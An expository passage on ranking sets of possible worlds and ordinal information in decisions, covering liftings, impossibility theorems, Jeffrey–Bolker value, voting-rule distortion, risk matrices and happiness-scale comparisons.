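Choosing an act usually narrows the possibilities to a set of worlds rather than a single one. The set of worlds in which a patient has an operation, for example, may include both good and bad ones. Someone who has ranked individual worlds must therefore still compare sets of worlds. Theorists call this step lifting, and different ways of lifting the same ranking can support opposite choices.

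### Three ways to lift a ranking

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter devised a test case in 1986, which von Fintel retells in *The best we can (expect to) get?* (2012). Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. In the best world he accepts and writes the review, and in the worst he accepts but never writes it. In the middle world he declines and someone less suited writes it. Accepting therefore leads to a set of two worlds, the best and the worst, while declining leads only to the middle one.

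One lifting compares sets by their best members. Accepting ranks higher under this rule because its set contains the best world of all. Another compares sets by their worst members, as maximin does, and ranks declining higher. A third counts set A as at least as good as set B if, for every world in B, A contains a world at least as good. Accepting is better under this rule too, because the world in which he accepts and writes the review is better than any world in which he declines.

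With finitely many worlds and a complete ranking, the matching rule always agrees with the comparison of best members. It is useful when the ranking is partial. Suppose a person can't compare gains in literacy with gains in longevity. Set A contains a world in which three more people learn to read and another in which three more people live to sixty. Set B contains the same two kinds of world, but with two more people instead of three. Neither set has a single best member, but every world in B has a better counterpart in A.

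None of these liftings depends on how likely Procrastinate is to write the review. He should probably decline if he almost never finishes what he accepts, but he should accept if he is reliable.

The right way to lift a ranking from individual items to sets also depends on what a set represents, as Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik explain in *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2001). If the set is a menu from which the chooser will later pick, and she cares only about what she ends up with, only its best member matters. If she will receive all the members together, as with a committee, adding a good one may help even if it is worse than the others. In a set of possible worlds, only one world will be actual and the chooser doesn't control which, so neither description fits.

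### Adding worlds with "or"

The philosopher David Lewis proposed the matching rule in 1973, and the linguist Angelika Kratzer used it to explain the phrase "at least as likely as". Her ranking orders worlds by likelihood instead of value. Holliday and Icard (2013), in *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals*, discuss a defect that Seth Yalcin found in this account. If A is at least as likely as B and at least as likely as C, the rule makes A at least as likely as "B or C", no matter how many worlds C adds to B.

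Suppose 32 teams enter the World Cup, with one world for each possible winner, and the world in which Brazil wins ranks highest. That one world matches each of the other 31, so the rule makes it at least as likely that Brazil wins as that some other team does, even if Brazil is only a slight favorite. The rule also implies that if rain is at least as likely as no rain, then rain is at least as likely as "rain or no rain", which is certain.

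Kratzer's 2012 revision of the rule sets aside the worlds that A and B share, and makes A at least as likely as B unless some remaining world in B ranks above every remaining world in A. Holliday and Icard credit Daniel Lassiter with observing that the revision doesn't help when A has no worlds in common with B or C, as in the World Cup example.

Their own repair requires each world in B to have a different match in A. Take four worlds, a, b, c and d, from most to least likely. The set {a, b} is more likely than {b, c}, because a can match b and b can match c. But {a} and {b, c} remain unranked, since one world can't match two. This is right because {b, c} is more likely than {a} if the four probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but less likely if they are 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05.

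This repair would be a mistake for value because it makes every set at least as good as any part of it, so a set containing Good and Bad would be better than one containing only Good. Two sets can together be more likely than a third that is more likely than either. But if A is at least as good as B and as C, and B and C don't overlap, A should be at least as good as "B or C", much as mixing two cool liquids doesn't produce a hot one. Lassiter's *Modality, Scale Structure, and Scalar Reasoning* (2014) uses this difference to argue for a probability scale for likelihood and an expected-value scale for obligation. The main defect of the original matching rule for value is that adding a terrible world to a set never makes the set worse.

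### Two impossibility theorems

In 1984, Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg asked what conditions a lifting could satisfy, instead of proposing more liftings. They assumed a complete ranking of worlds without ties and considered two axioms.

Dominance requires that a set get better when a world better than all its members is added, and worse when a world worse than all of them is added. Independence requires that if set A is better than set B, A is still at least as good as B after a world that was in neither is added to both. Geist and Endriss, in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014), consider both axioms very plausible for someone who knows which outcomes are possible but nothing about their probabilities.

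Kannai and Peleg proved that if there are at least six worlds, no complete and transitive ranking of all the non-empty sets satisfies both axioms. Barberà and colleagues give a short proof, which begins by showing that every set must tie with the pair of its best and worst members.

If the worlds are numbered from best to worst, {1} is better than {1, 2} by dominance. Adding world 3 to both shows that {1, 3} is at least as good as {1, 2, 3}. Dominance also makes {2, 3} better than {3}, and adding world 1 to both shows that {1, 2, 3} is at least as good as {1, 3}. So {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3} are equally good. The same argument works for larger sets.

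If {3} is better than {2, 5}, then adding world 6 to both leaves {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}. Adding the worlds in between doesn't change how good a set is, so {3, 4, 5, 6} is at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. But the second set is the first with a better world, 2, added, so by dominance the second should be better.

If {3} is not better than {2, 5}, then by completeness {2, 5} is at least as good as {3}, and therefore better than {4}. Adding world 1 to both makes {1, 2, 5} at least as good as {1, 4}. Filling in the middle worlds makes {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. But the first set is the second with a worse world added, so by dominance it should be worse. Both possibilities therefore contradict dominance.

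Suitable rankings exist when there are five worlds or fewer. The limit falls to three if the comparison of two sets may depend only on how the worlds in one rank against the worlds in the other.

Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik proved a related theorem in the same year. They strengthened independence so that adding x to both sets must leave A strictly better than B. This let them use a weak form of dominance, which requires only that the better of two worlds be better than the pair, and the pair better than the worse world. With three or more worlds, no relation between sets satisfies both conditions, not even an incomplete or intransitive one. The proof repeats the argument about {1, 2, 3}. Strict independence makes {1, 3} both better and worse than {1, 2, 3}.

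### Which axiom to give up

Kannai and Peleg credit Peter Fishburn with an explanation of how the axioms conflict. Dominance tends to exclude rankings based on the total value of a set's members, and independence excludes rankings based on their average value. The table compares both methods with the liftings by best and worst member for the case where all utilities are positive.

| Value of a set | Add a world better than all members | Add a world worse than all members | Independence |
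|---|---|---|---|
| Best member | improves | no change | holds |
| Worst member | no change | worsens | holds |
| Total utility | improves | improves | holds |
| Average utility | improves | worsens | fails |

Averages violate independence. Suppose A contains one world with utility 5, and B contains two worlds with utilities 7 and 2. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so A is better. Adding a world with utility 1 to both lowers the averages to 3 for A and about 3.33 for B, so B is now better. A's average falls further because the new world makes up half of A but only a third of B.

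For sets of possible worlds, independence is the axiom to give up. Expected utility implies dominance for any probabilities that give each world some chance of being actual. It does not imply independence, because the same world can be a large part of one prospect and a small part of another.

Combined with dominance, independence also implausibly implies that every set of worlds ties with the pair of its best and worst members. For example, a set containing the best world, the worst world and 998 worlds nearly as good as the best ties with a set in which the 998 are instead nearly as bad as the worst.

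Giving up completeness instead does not remove this tie, because its proof doesn't use completeness. A partial ranking can satisfy both of Kannai and Peleg's axioms by making A at least as good as B when A's best and worst members are each at least as good as B's. But the worlds in between still don't affect the ranking.

Another way to avoid the conflict between the axioms is to rank only some of the sets. Maly (2021), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, notes that the axioms are always compatible for families of sets that don't overlap. The acts available to a chooser often form such a family, since Procrastinate doesn't both accept and decline in any world. But then the axioms don't help rank the acts, because the family never contains both a set and the same set with a world added. For families whose sets do overlap, Maly shows that checking whether the axioms are compatible under every ranking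 of the worlds is computationally hard. It remains hard, though less so, if the ranking of sets may be incomplete.

### Splitting one state into two

Lifting to sets discards the number of states in which an act yields each outcome. Barberà and colleagues acknowledge that this loses information, but point out that the number may reflect only an arbitrary way of dividing up the states.

Suppose the walker with the umbrella assigns utility 10 to a very comfortable stroll, 6 to a comfortable one and 0 to a miserable wet one. She has no idea how likely rain is, so she treats the states she lists as equally likely.

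| | Rain | Dry | Average | Average if "dry" becomes "sunny" and "cloudy but dry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 5 | 6.67 |

She takes the umbrella when there are two states but leaves it at home when there are three, although she has learned nothing about the weather. The split also changes the verdict of likely dominance if we apply it by counting states. The acts tie with two states, but after the split, leaving the umbrella does better in two of the three. Maximin recommends taking the umbrella either way, because splitting a state doesn't change an act's worst outcome.

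In 1954, the mathematician John Milnor stated an axiom called column duplication. Under this axiom, if a table has a row for each act and a column for each state, adding a copy of an existing column must not change the ranking of the acts. Maximin satisfies the axiom, and treating every listed state as equally likely violates it.

The axiom is reasonable only for someone with no evidence about the probabilities. The six faces of a fair die deserve equal weight because of how the die works, and merging two of them into one state should not reduce their combined weight. A person with probabilities can split a state without changing the answer by dividing its probability between the parts, much as dividing an option's size prevented perfect clones from changing its Borda score. Maximin avoids the need for such weights only by ignoring probability.

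### The dispute over "ought"

Linguists disagree about whether an ordering of worlds is enough to explain the word "ought". In Kratzer's theory, the context supplies a set of relevant worlds and a set of ideals, such as keeping promises. One world is at least as good as another if it fulfils every ideal that the other fulfils. "You ought to do X" is true if you do X in all the best relevant worlds.

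This seems to give the wrong answer for Procrastinate. He accepts in the best world, so he ought to accept, even though he would never write the review. Von Fintel answers that the story shifts the context. If it is a given that he won't write the review, the world in which he writes it is irrelevant, and he ought to decline. If writing it is a real possibility, he ought to accept and write it. It sounds wrong to say both that he ought to accept and write the review and that he ought not to accept.

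That reply is less helpful when the chooser can't rule out any of the worlds. In a case that Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane made famous, ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Floodwater is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft.

| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 saved | none saved |
| Block B | none saved | 10 saved |
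| Block neither | 9 saved | 9 saved |

The sentence "They ought to block neither shaft" seems clearly true. But in the best worlds they block the right shaft, so Kratzer's theory appears to make the sentence false.

Lassiter (2011), in *Measurement and Modality*, argues that words such as "ought" should be analyzed like scalar words such as "tall". As von Fintel describes the proposal, someone ought to do an act if its expected value is significantly higher than the average for the relevant alternatives. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking A or B saves five on average and blocking neither saves nine. The average of the three options is about 6.3, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

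As in the choice between Fair and a gamble on Good or Bad, the order of the outcomes doesn't determine which option is better. If blocking neither shaft saved two miners instead of nine, the six worlds would stay in the same order, but blocking a shaft would save more people on average.

Defenders of Kratzer's approach have tried several repairs. Nate Charlow treats saving nine and saving ten as equally good, because nine is the most the rescuers can guarantee. This avoids the conclusion that the rescuers ought to block a shaft, but it doesn't imply that they ought to block neither. Fabrizio Cariani, Stefan Kaufmann and Magdalena Schwager group the worlds by what the rescuers do and rank the groups instead of the worlds. This gives the right answer but requires a way to rank the groups.

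The best reply, which von Fintel takes from Daniel Büring and Kratzer, is that the critics rank the worlds in the wrong order. In every relevant world, the rescuers don't know where the miners are. So in a world where they block the right shaft, they risked ten lives and were lucky. It is reasonable to rank this below a world where they safely save nine. The best worlds are then those where they block neither shaft, and Kratzer's theory gives the right answer without mentioning probabilities.

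This reply is persuasive as an account of what "ought" means. Kratzer asks why the meaning of a word should include a theory of rational choice, and allows that decision theory may still be needed to justify the ranking. But someone deciding what to do can't start from such a ranking. They have to judge whether the risk is worth taking before they can rank the worlds, and they might have to reverse the ranking if blocking neither shaft saved only two miners.

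Lassiter's rule has its own problem with grouping, because it compares an option with the average of the alternatives. von Fintel imagines someone who owes a friend an apology and must look him in the eye while making it. Driving over or making a video call would both work, while an email, a text message or a letter would be much worse. Driving and calling are both well above average, so the rule implies that he ought to drive and that he ought to call. But he ought to do one or the other, and it doesn't matter which.

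Conditionals are harder for Kratzer's defenders to explain. "If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A" sounds true, even though the rescuers wouldn't know the miners were in A if they were. von Fintel suggests that people take the sentence to be about what would in fact be best, or about what to do after learning that the miners are in A. In support, he points out that "If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A" sounds false when said by observers who can't contact the rescuers.

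### Ranking propositions directly

Richard Jeffrey avoided lifting by starting with a ranking of propositions, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). "Procrastinate accepts" is a proposition, and so are "it rains" and "he accepts and never writes the review". If we think of a proposition as a set of worlds, its value is the probability-weighted average of the values of its members. For two propositions A and B that can't both be true,

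V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose writing the review has value 10, declining has 6, and accepting without writing has 0. If Procrastinate would write the review with probability 0.1 after accepting, accepting has an expected value of 1, so he should decline. He should accept only if that probability exceeds 0.6. Dividing "accepts and never writes" into more detailed propositions makes no difference, because their probabilities add up to that of the original.

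Jeffrey's rule satisfies dominance when every world has a positive probability, but it violates independence. The theory uses that violation to get information about probability, not just value, from preferences among propositions. Suppose A and B are equally good, and C is worse than both and incompatible with either. If "A or C" is better than "B or C", adding C lowers the value less for A than for B, so A must be more probable than B.

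The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out axioms under which a ranking of propositions fits Jeffrey's formula. But the ranking determines less than it does in the theories of Savage or von Neumann and Morgenstern. The next table gives two sets of probabilities and values for three worlds, x1, x2 and x3.

| Proposition | Value if the probabilities are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Value if they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |
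|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| x1 or x2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 or x3 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x2 or x3 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 or x3 | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| x3 | −1 | −2 |

Both columns rank all seven propositions the same way. But in the first, x2 lies halfway between x1 and x3, while in the second the gap below x2 is three times the gap above it. Bolker's theory uses infinitely many propositions, but the same kind of ambiguity remains unless the values have no upper limit and no lower limit. In other cases, settling the sizes of the gaps requires further information, such as the chooser's probabilities.

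In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) defends the Jeffrey–Bolker framework for a different reason. Demski criticises the view that a rational agent must have a utility function defined on complete physical descriptions of the universe. Someone who cares about beauty or consciousness would then need a function that identifies these things from an arrangement of particles. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, an agent can value propositions about tables or people directly. A world is a proposition that leaves nothing out, and the framework doesn't require any such propositions to exist. Demski finds it easier to believe that people have expectations about propositions than that they have a utility function over worlds.

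His other argument concerns computation. Suppose pressing a button is worth 10 whenever the agent does it, but never pressing it is worth −10. A program that calculates utility from a complete history can search for the day on which the agent presses the button, but the search won't end if there is no such day. An agent that values propositions needs only a probability that it will eventually press the button. If this starts at 1/2, the expected value is 0. If a day passes without a press and the probability falls to 1/3, the expected value falls to about −3.3. The agent can update this value each day without evaluating an infinite history. Since pressing the button now is worth 10, it should do so at once.

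A reviewer of Demski's essay agreed that tying preferences to a particular theory of physics is a problem, since people's preferences should survive a change in that theory. But the reviewer thought Demski's framework only hinted at a solution, because it didn't specify the language in which an agent forms its propositions or how the agent should revise those propositions' values after an observation. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs utility functions that a program can't compute.

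## What is lost when the sizes of differences are dropped

Suppose three states are equally likely. Act A does better than act B by 1 unit of utility in two of them and worse by 100 units in the third. The utilities might be as follows.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 101 | 0 | 67.3 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Act B is like an insurance policy that costs 1 and covers a loss of 101. A rule that considers only which act is more likely to do better, such as likely dominance, selects A, because A does better with probability 2/3. But A's expected value is about 32.7 units lower than B's. If A is worse by L in state 3, instead of by 100, the difference in expected value is (L − 2)/3, which grows without limit as L increases, and the rule still selects A.

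### Distortion

In 2006, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a way to measure such losses. They studied elections in which each voter has a utility for every option but reports only a ranking, and a voting rule picks the winner from the rankings alone. The rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best option's total utility to the winner's, over all rankings and all utilities that fit them. A distortion of 3 means that the best option can be worth up to three times as much as the winner.

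If utilities can be any size, every rule that always picks a single option has unlimited distortion. Suppose one voter prefers a to b and another prefers b to a. If the rule picks a, the first voter might value a at 1 and the second might value b at 1,000, with both valuing the other option at 0. If it picks b, the numbers might be the other way round. Drawing one of m options at random, by contrast, gives an expected total of at least 1/m of the best one, as long as no utility is negative.

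Researchers therefore usually assume that each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1. Even then, a rule that always picks a single option can't have a distortion below 3. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) shows this with n voters split evenly between two options, a and b. If the rule picks a, the voters who prefer a might value each option at about 1/2, while the others value b at 1 and a at 0. The total utility is then about n/4 for a and 3n/4 for b, a ratio of 3. A coin toss between the options would give n/2 in expectation, which reduces the ratio to 1.5.

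More options make the problem worse. Suppose there are ten options and 80 voters. Eight of the options have ten supporters each, who rank them first. The supporters of four of these options all rank Y second, and the supporters of the other four all rank Z second. Picking Y or Z is risky because both would total zero if every voter cared only about her first choice. Suppose the rule instead picks X, one of the eight, whose supporters rank Z second. They might value all ten options equally, at 0.1 each, while the 40 voters who rank Y second value it and their first choice at 0.5 each. If everyone else cares only about her first choice, the total is 1 for X and 21 for Y. With m options, Y's total in the same construction is about m²/4 times X's.

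Plurality, which picks the option with the most first places, comes within a constant factor of this limit. Its winner is the first choice of at least n/m voters. Each of these voters values it at 1/m or more, because a person's favourite of m options is worth at least the average. The winner's total is therefore at least n/m². No option can total more than n, so the distortion is at most m².

The Borda count has no such guarantee. Suppose one voter ranks four options A, B, D, C and another ranks them C, B, D, A. B wins with 4 points, ahead of A and C with 3 each and D with 2. But if both voters care only about their first choices, B is worth nothing to either of them, even though it looks like a good compromise.

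Rules that choose by lottery can have much lower distortion. With 100 options, the construction above shows that any rule that always picks a single option has a distortion of at least 2,450. For lotteries, Craig Boutilier and colleagues proved in 2015 that the distortion must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, and in 2024 another group found a rule that matches this rate. An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 100 voters and 100 options, and ten of the options have ten supporters each. Any lottery must give at least one of these ten options a probability of 0.1 or less. Its supporters might value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 90 voters value every option at 0.01. That option then has a total value of 10.9, and every other option has 0.9. The lottery's expected total is at most 1.9, so the best option is worth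 at least 5.7 times as much.

In all these examples with normalised utilities, each voter values some number of her top options equally and the rest at zero. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, prove that the worst case can always take this form. They use this to compute the best lottery for any given set of rankings. A particular set may be much less vulnerable to distortion than the worst case suggests. They also calculate the exact distortion of several randomised scoring rules for up to five options. These values are well below the general limits and lead them to recommend different rules.

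The order in which options appear can matter too. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, consider options that arrive one at a time, such as job applicants, and can't be reconsidered once rejected. With enough options, the lowest distortion a deterministic rule can achieve here is about two thirds of the number of options times the number of voters.

### When costs are distances

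Another branch of this research replaces utilities with distances. Voters and options are points in a space, such as a range of political opinion, and an option's distance from a voter measures how bad it is for her. The rule uses only each voter's ranking of the options by distance, and it is designed to choose an option whose total distance from the voters is low.

The lower limit of 3 applies here as well. Suppose options a and b are 1 unit apart, half the voters are midway between them, and the other half are at b. The voters in the middle are indifferent, so suppose they rank a first. The voters' average distance is 3/4 from a and 1/4 from b, so a rule that picks a has a ratio of 3. If the rule picks b instead, the same rankings could come from voters who rank b first but are midway, with the rest at a, and the ratio is again 3.

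In this setting, however, the distortion need not grow with the number of options. In 2015, Elliot Anshelevich and colleagues showed that Copeland's rule, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head majority votes, has a distortion of at most 5. In 2020, Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found a rule with a distortion of at most 3.

Researchers have nearly settled the question for lotteries as well. Picking a random voter's favourite has a distortion just under 3, and a rule from 2024 lowered the upper bound to 2.753. Two papers lowered it to 2.5 in 2026. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) then lowered it to 2.1441, and *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) to 2.1248. No lottery can do better than 2.11264. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol produced Shah's proofs under his guidance, and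 the main ideas in Cai and colleagues' analysis came from the same model and later from GPT-6 Astra.

Many of these rules build on maximal lotteries, which come from a game in which two players each name an option and a randomly chosen voter picks the one she prefers. A maximal lottery gives the probability of naming each option so that no opponent can expect to beat a player who follows it. In the rule that Cai and colleagues generalise, one player draws several options from her lottery and the other names a single challenger.

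The next table gives the lowest possible distortion with m options.

| | Always pick one option | Use a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities of any size | no limit | m |
| Each voter's utilities add up to 1 | grows as m² | grows as √m |
| Costs are distances | 3 | between 2.11264 and 2.1248 |

The figures in the bottom row assume that the rule can use each voter's full ranking. Likely dominance uses less information, and its equivalent in an election would use only the share of voters who prefer one option to another. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) shows that the lowest possible distortion for rules that use only these shares is between 3.1828 and 3.8284 if they choose an option without a lottery, and 3 if they can use one.

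### From voters to states

We can apply these results to decisions under uncertainty by again replacing voters with states. An option's total utility then becomes an act's expected utility. The arithmetic is the same, but the assumptions that keep distortion low are harder to justify for states than for voters.

Normalisation is the main difficulty. Shah explains that rankings can't put different voters' utilities on a common scale. Making each voter's utilities add up to 1 gives all voters equal weight, which many people consider fair. But fairness is no reason to give states of the world equal weight. The utilities all belong to one person and are already on one scale, and far more may be at stake in a state with a fire than in one without.

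Suppose A yields 1, 1 and 0 in the three equally likely states, and B yields 0, 0 and 100. B's expected utility is 32.7 higher than A's because of its large advantage in the third state. If we normalise each state's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, that advantage shrinks from 100 to 1, and A appears to have twice the expected utility of B.

Distortion also depends on where zero is, which a cardinal scale does not fix. In the table at the start, B has 1.49 times the expected utility of A. Adding 1,000 to every utility reduces the ratio to 1.03, and with the utilities in the previous paragraph the ratio is 50. The expected loss is 32.7 in all three cases.

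The distance assumption suits some decisions. For example, a doctor may not know which dose a patient needs, and the harm may be proportional to the difference between the dose she gives and the right one. The acts (doses she could give) and the states (doses the patient might need) are then points on a line. If she can rank the doses for each state, and knows how likely each state is, she can find a dose whose expected harm is at most three times the minimum.

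But this limits only the ratio. Suppose dose A does less harm than dose B by 1 in two of three equally likely states, and more by 100 in the third. The right dose in the first two states could be almost halfway between A and B, so that the harms are 49.5 for A and 50.5 for B. In the third state, the harms could be 100 for A and 0 for B. The totals across the three states are 199 for A and 101 for B, a ratio of less than 2, but A still does 32.7 more harm on average. The ratio is low because B also does considerable harm.

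A better measure for cardinal utility is the loss as a share of the difference in utility between the worst and best outcomes. This share doesn't depend on the choice of zero or unit, and a ranking of outcomes alone puts limits on it. The earlier formula for stochastic dominance multiplies each gap in utility between neighbouring outcomes by a difference in probability. If the whole range is 1, the gaps add up to 1, so the difference in expected utility lies between the smallest and largest of these differences in probability.

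In the three-act cycle, for example, the multipliers for h over g are 0.10 and −0.05, so a person who chooses h over g gains at most 0.10 of the range and loses at most 0.05. Even without knowing the gaps, she can see that she would lose fairly little by choosing wrongly.

The limits are much wider for A and B in the table at the start. A gives a 2/3 chance of the best outcome and a 1/3 chance of the worst, while B guarantees the middle one. Choosing A over B could gain up to 2/3 of the range or lose up to 1/3. The actual loss is 0.32 of the range, close to the largest possible. But a person who had only the ranking and wanted to keep her largest possible loss small would still choose A, so this kind of caution doesn't help her without some idea of the gaps between outcomes.

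Voting rules also make no use of a single chooser's ability to compare outcomes across states. With the original probabilities in the three-act cycle, the maximal lottery gives f probability 0.3, g 0.2 and h 0.5. This makes h the most likely choice, even though f stochastically dominates both g and h.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations assess hazards with a risk matrix, a table with rows for categories of likelihood and columns for categories of severity. Each cell contains a rating such as low, medium or high. The matrix combines two rankings, neither of which shows how much more likely or severe one category is than the next.

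*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells an example from the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency category. The first leak gets a medium rating because the severity of its spills counts as negligible, while the second gets a high rating. But at five ounces an hour, the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

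The error arises because the top frequency category includes both one spill a week and 840 spills a week, while the severity categories separate a one-ounce spill from a ten-pound spill. Severity therefore determines the rating.

In 2008 Cox showed that a risk matrix can be worse than guessing. A two-by-two matrix can show how. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, with the line between low and high at 0.5, and the size of a risk is their product. The matrix rates a hazard as low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Suppose also that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, so likelier hazards are less severe.

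| Likelihood | Severity | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | medium |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | low |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | medium |

Every hazard rated low has a product above 0.125, and every hazard rated medium has one below it. So whenever the matrix rates two of these hazards differently, it puts them in the wrong order. If severity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.75, the ratings differ for 4/9 of random pairs. Someone who followed the matrix for those pairs and tossed a coin for the rest would be right 28% of the time, compared with 50% by always tossing a coin.

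The result depends on the negative correlation. If more likely hazards also tend to be more severe, the two rankings mostly agree, and a hazard that is higher in both is a greater risk whatever the sizes of the steps. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software company, quotes Cox as saying that matrices can be very useful in that case but "worse than useless" with a negative correlation. Negative correlations may be common, since minor spills, for example, happen more often than major ones.

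Even without such a correlation, matrices give little guidance. Cox found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. The ratings can't be added up either. A matrix doesn't show how many low risks are as bad as a medium one, so a manager can't use it to decide whether to fix ten small problems or one larger one.

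### Happiness scales

Surveys often ask people how happy they are and offer a few ordered answers. Researchers number the answers and compare averages. *A Happy Probability* (2024) gives the example of the World Happiness Report, which ranked Finland first in 2023 with an average life satisfaction of 7.8 out of 10.

Such an average assumes that the steps between answers are the same size. Suppose two groups answer as follows.

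| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average with 1, 2, 3 | Average with 1, 2.5, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.10 | 2.45 |
| Group Y | 20% | 45% | 35% | 2.15 | 2.375 |

Group Y is happier on average if the steps between categories are equal, but group X is happier on average if the lower step is more than 1.5 times the upper one. The order can reverse because Y has more people than X in both the top and bottom categories, so neither group stochastically dominates the other.

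In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that this problem affects nearly all comparisons of average happiness. Each answer covers a range of feelings, so even a complete table of answers leaves much of the distribution unknown. Economists often fill in the rest by assuming that happiness has a normal distribution in each group. But if the groups' variances differ at all, some increasing relabelling reverses the order of their means.

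Suppose happiness is normally distributed in two groups, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in the first, and mean 0.9 and standard deviation 1.2 in the second. Replacing each person's happiness x with e^(cx), where c is positive, keeps everyone in the same order. A group with mean μ and standard deviation σ then has an average of e^(cμ + c²σ²/2). The exponent is c + 0.5c² for the first group and 0.9c + 0.72c² for the second, so the second group has the higher average if c is above about 0.45. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger standard deviation, replacing x with −e^(−cx) keeps everyone in the same order but reverses the order of the group averages when c is large enough.

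In a companion paper, Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings, including the U-shaped relation between happiness and age, the effects of marriage, children and disability, and the "Easterlin paradox" that countries do not seem to become happier as they grow richer. None of the nine followed from the answers without assumptions about how happiness is distributed. Carsten Schröder and Shlomo Yitzhaki had already found in 2017 that a relabelling could reverse 47 of the 48 differences in average life satisfaction they examined between men and women.

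One reply is to compare medians instead of means. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019) recommend this in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, because medians keep their order however the scale is relabelled, as long as higher levels of happiness still get higher numbers. According to an article on VoxEU, many older results can be kept this way. The usual statistical models assume a symmetric distribution of happiness, whose mean and median are the same, so economists can reinterpret their estimates as describing medians.

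Comparing medians protects the findings but changes what they are about. In the table of answers, the median answer in both groups is "pretty happy", although Y has twice as many unhappy people. A government that wants to know whether a policy does more good than harm needs to count large improvements for a few people, even though these may not change the median.

Others argue that the relabellings needed to reverse results are too extreme to matter. In *How threatening are transformations of reported happiness to subjective wellbeing research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik argue that Bond and Lang's reversals imply that people answer survey questions in an implausible way. *A Happy Probability* similarly proposes asking how close the scales are to cardinal, since small departures may make no practical difference.

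Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested this by reproducing 1,601 regressions from 72 papers on wellbeing in leading economics journals and searching for the mildest relabelling of the scale that would reverse each result. They measured how unequal the steps on a scale are, from 0 for equal steps to 1 for the most extreme relabelling. To decide which relabellings were plausible, they ran an experiment on how people use such scales. It found only mild departures from equal steps, and they took their upper estimate as the limit.

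About 20% of the results changed sign under some plausible relabelling, and about 60% did if any relabelling was allowed. The signs of the other 40% don't depend on the sizes of the steps. To identify these results, the researchers split the scale into "at or below this answer" and "above it" at each possible point. No relabelling can reverse an effect that has the same direction at every split, which is a form of stochastic dominance. Results from natural experiments were less likely to reverse, as were those with strong statistical support. Of the estimates originally significant at the 0.1% level, about 94% remained significant at the 5% level under every relabelling.

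Comparisons of size were much less reliable. Under plausible relabellings, the estimated income needed to make up for unemployment could vary by a factor of ten. So Bond and Lang are right that the answers alone seldom establish a difference in means. Modest evidence about how people use the scale does support most claims about direction, but not the precise claims about trade-offs that governments need when they put a monetary value on wellbeing.

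### When little is lost

A chooser who has only a ranking loses no expected utility by taking an act that stochastically dominates all the others. If an act falls only slightly short of dominating another, choosing it can't lose much either. When its chance of reaching each level of the ranking or higher is at most 0.02 below the other act's, the loss in expected utility is at most 2% of the utility range from the worst outcome to the best.

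For likely dominance, the sizes of gains and losses matter only through their averages. Suppose the rule selects f over g, where f does better with probability p and worse with probability q. The choice is correct if

p × (average gain) > q × (average loss),

where the gains are f's advantages in the states where it does better, and the losses are its disadvantages in the others. Since p is greater than q, the rule can be wrong only if losses are larger than gains on average. In the example of A and B, it would select the better act as long as the loss in state 3 was below 2. When the probabilities are closer, there is less room for error. At 51% against 49%, an average loss only 5% larger than the average gain makes the choice wrong.

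The individual differences can vary widely as long as they don't tend to be larger when f has the worse outcome. If the average gain and the average loss are equal, likely dominance always agrees with expected utility. It fails when an act usually turns out slightly better than the alternative but occasionally turns out much worse, as with driving without a seat belt or going without insurance. Risk matrices fail for a similar reason when the severe hazards are the rare ones.

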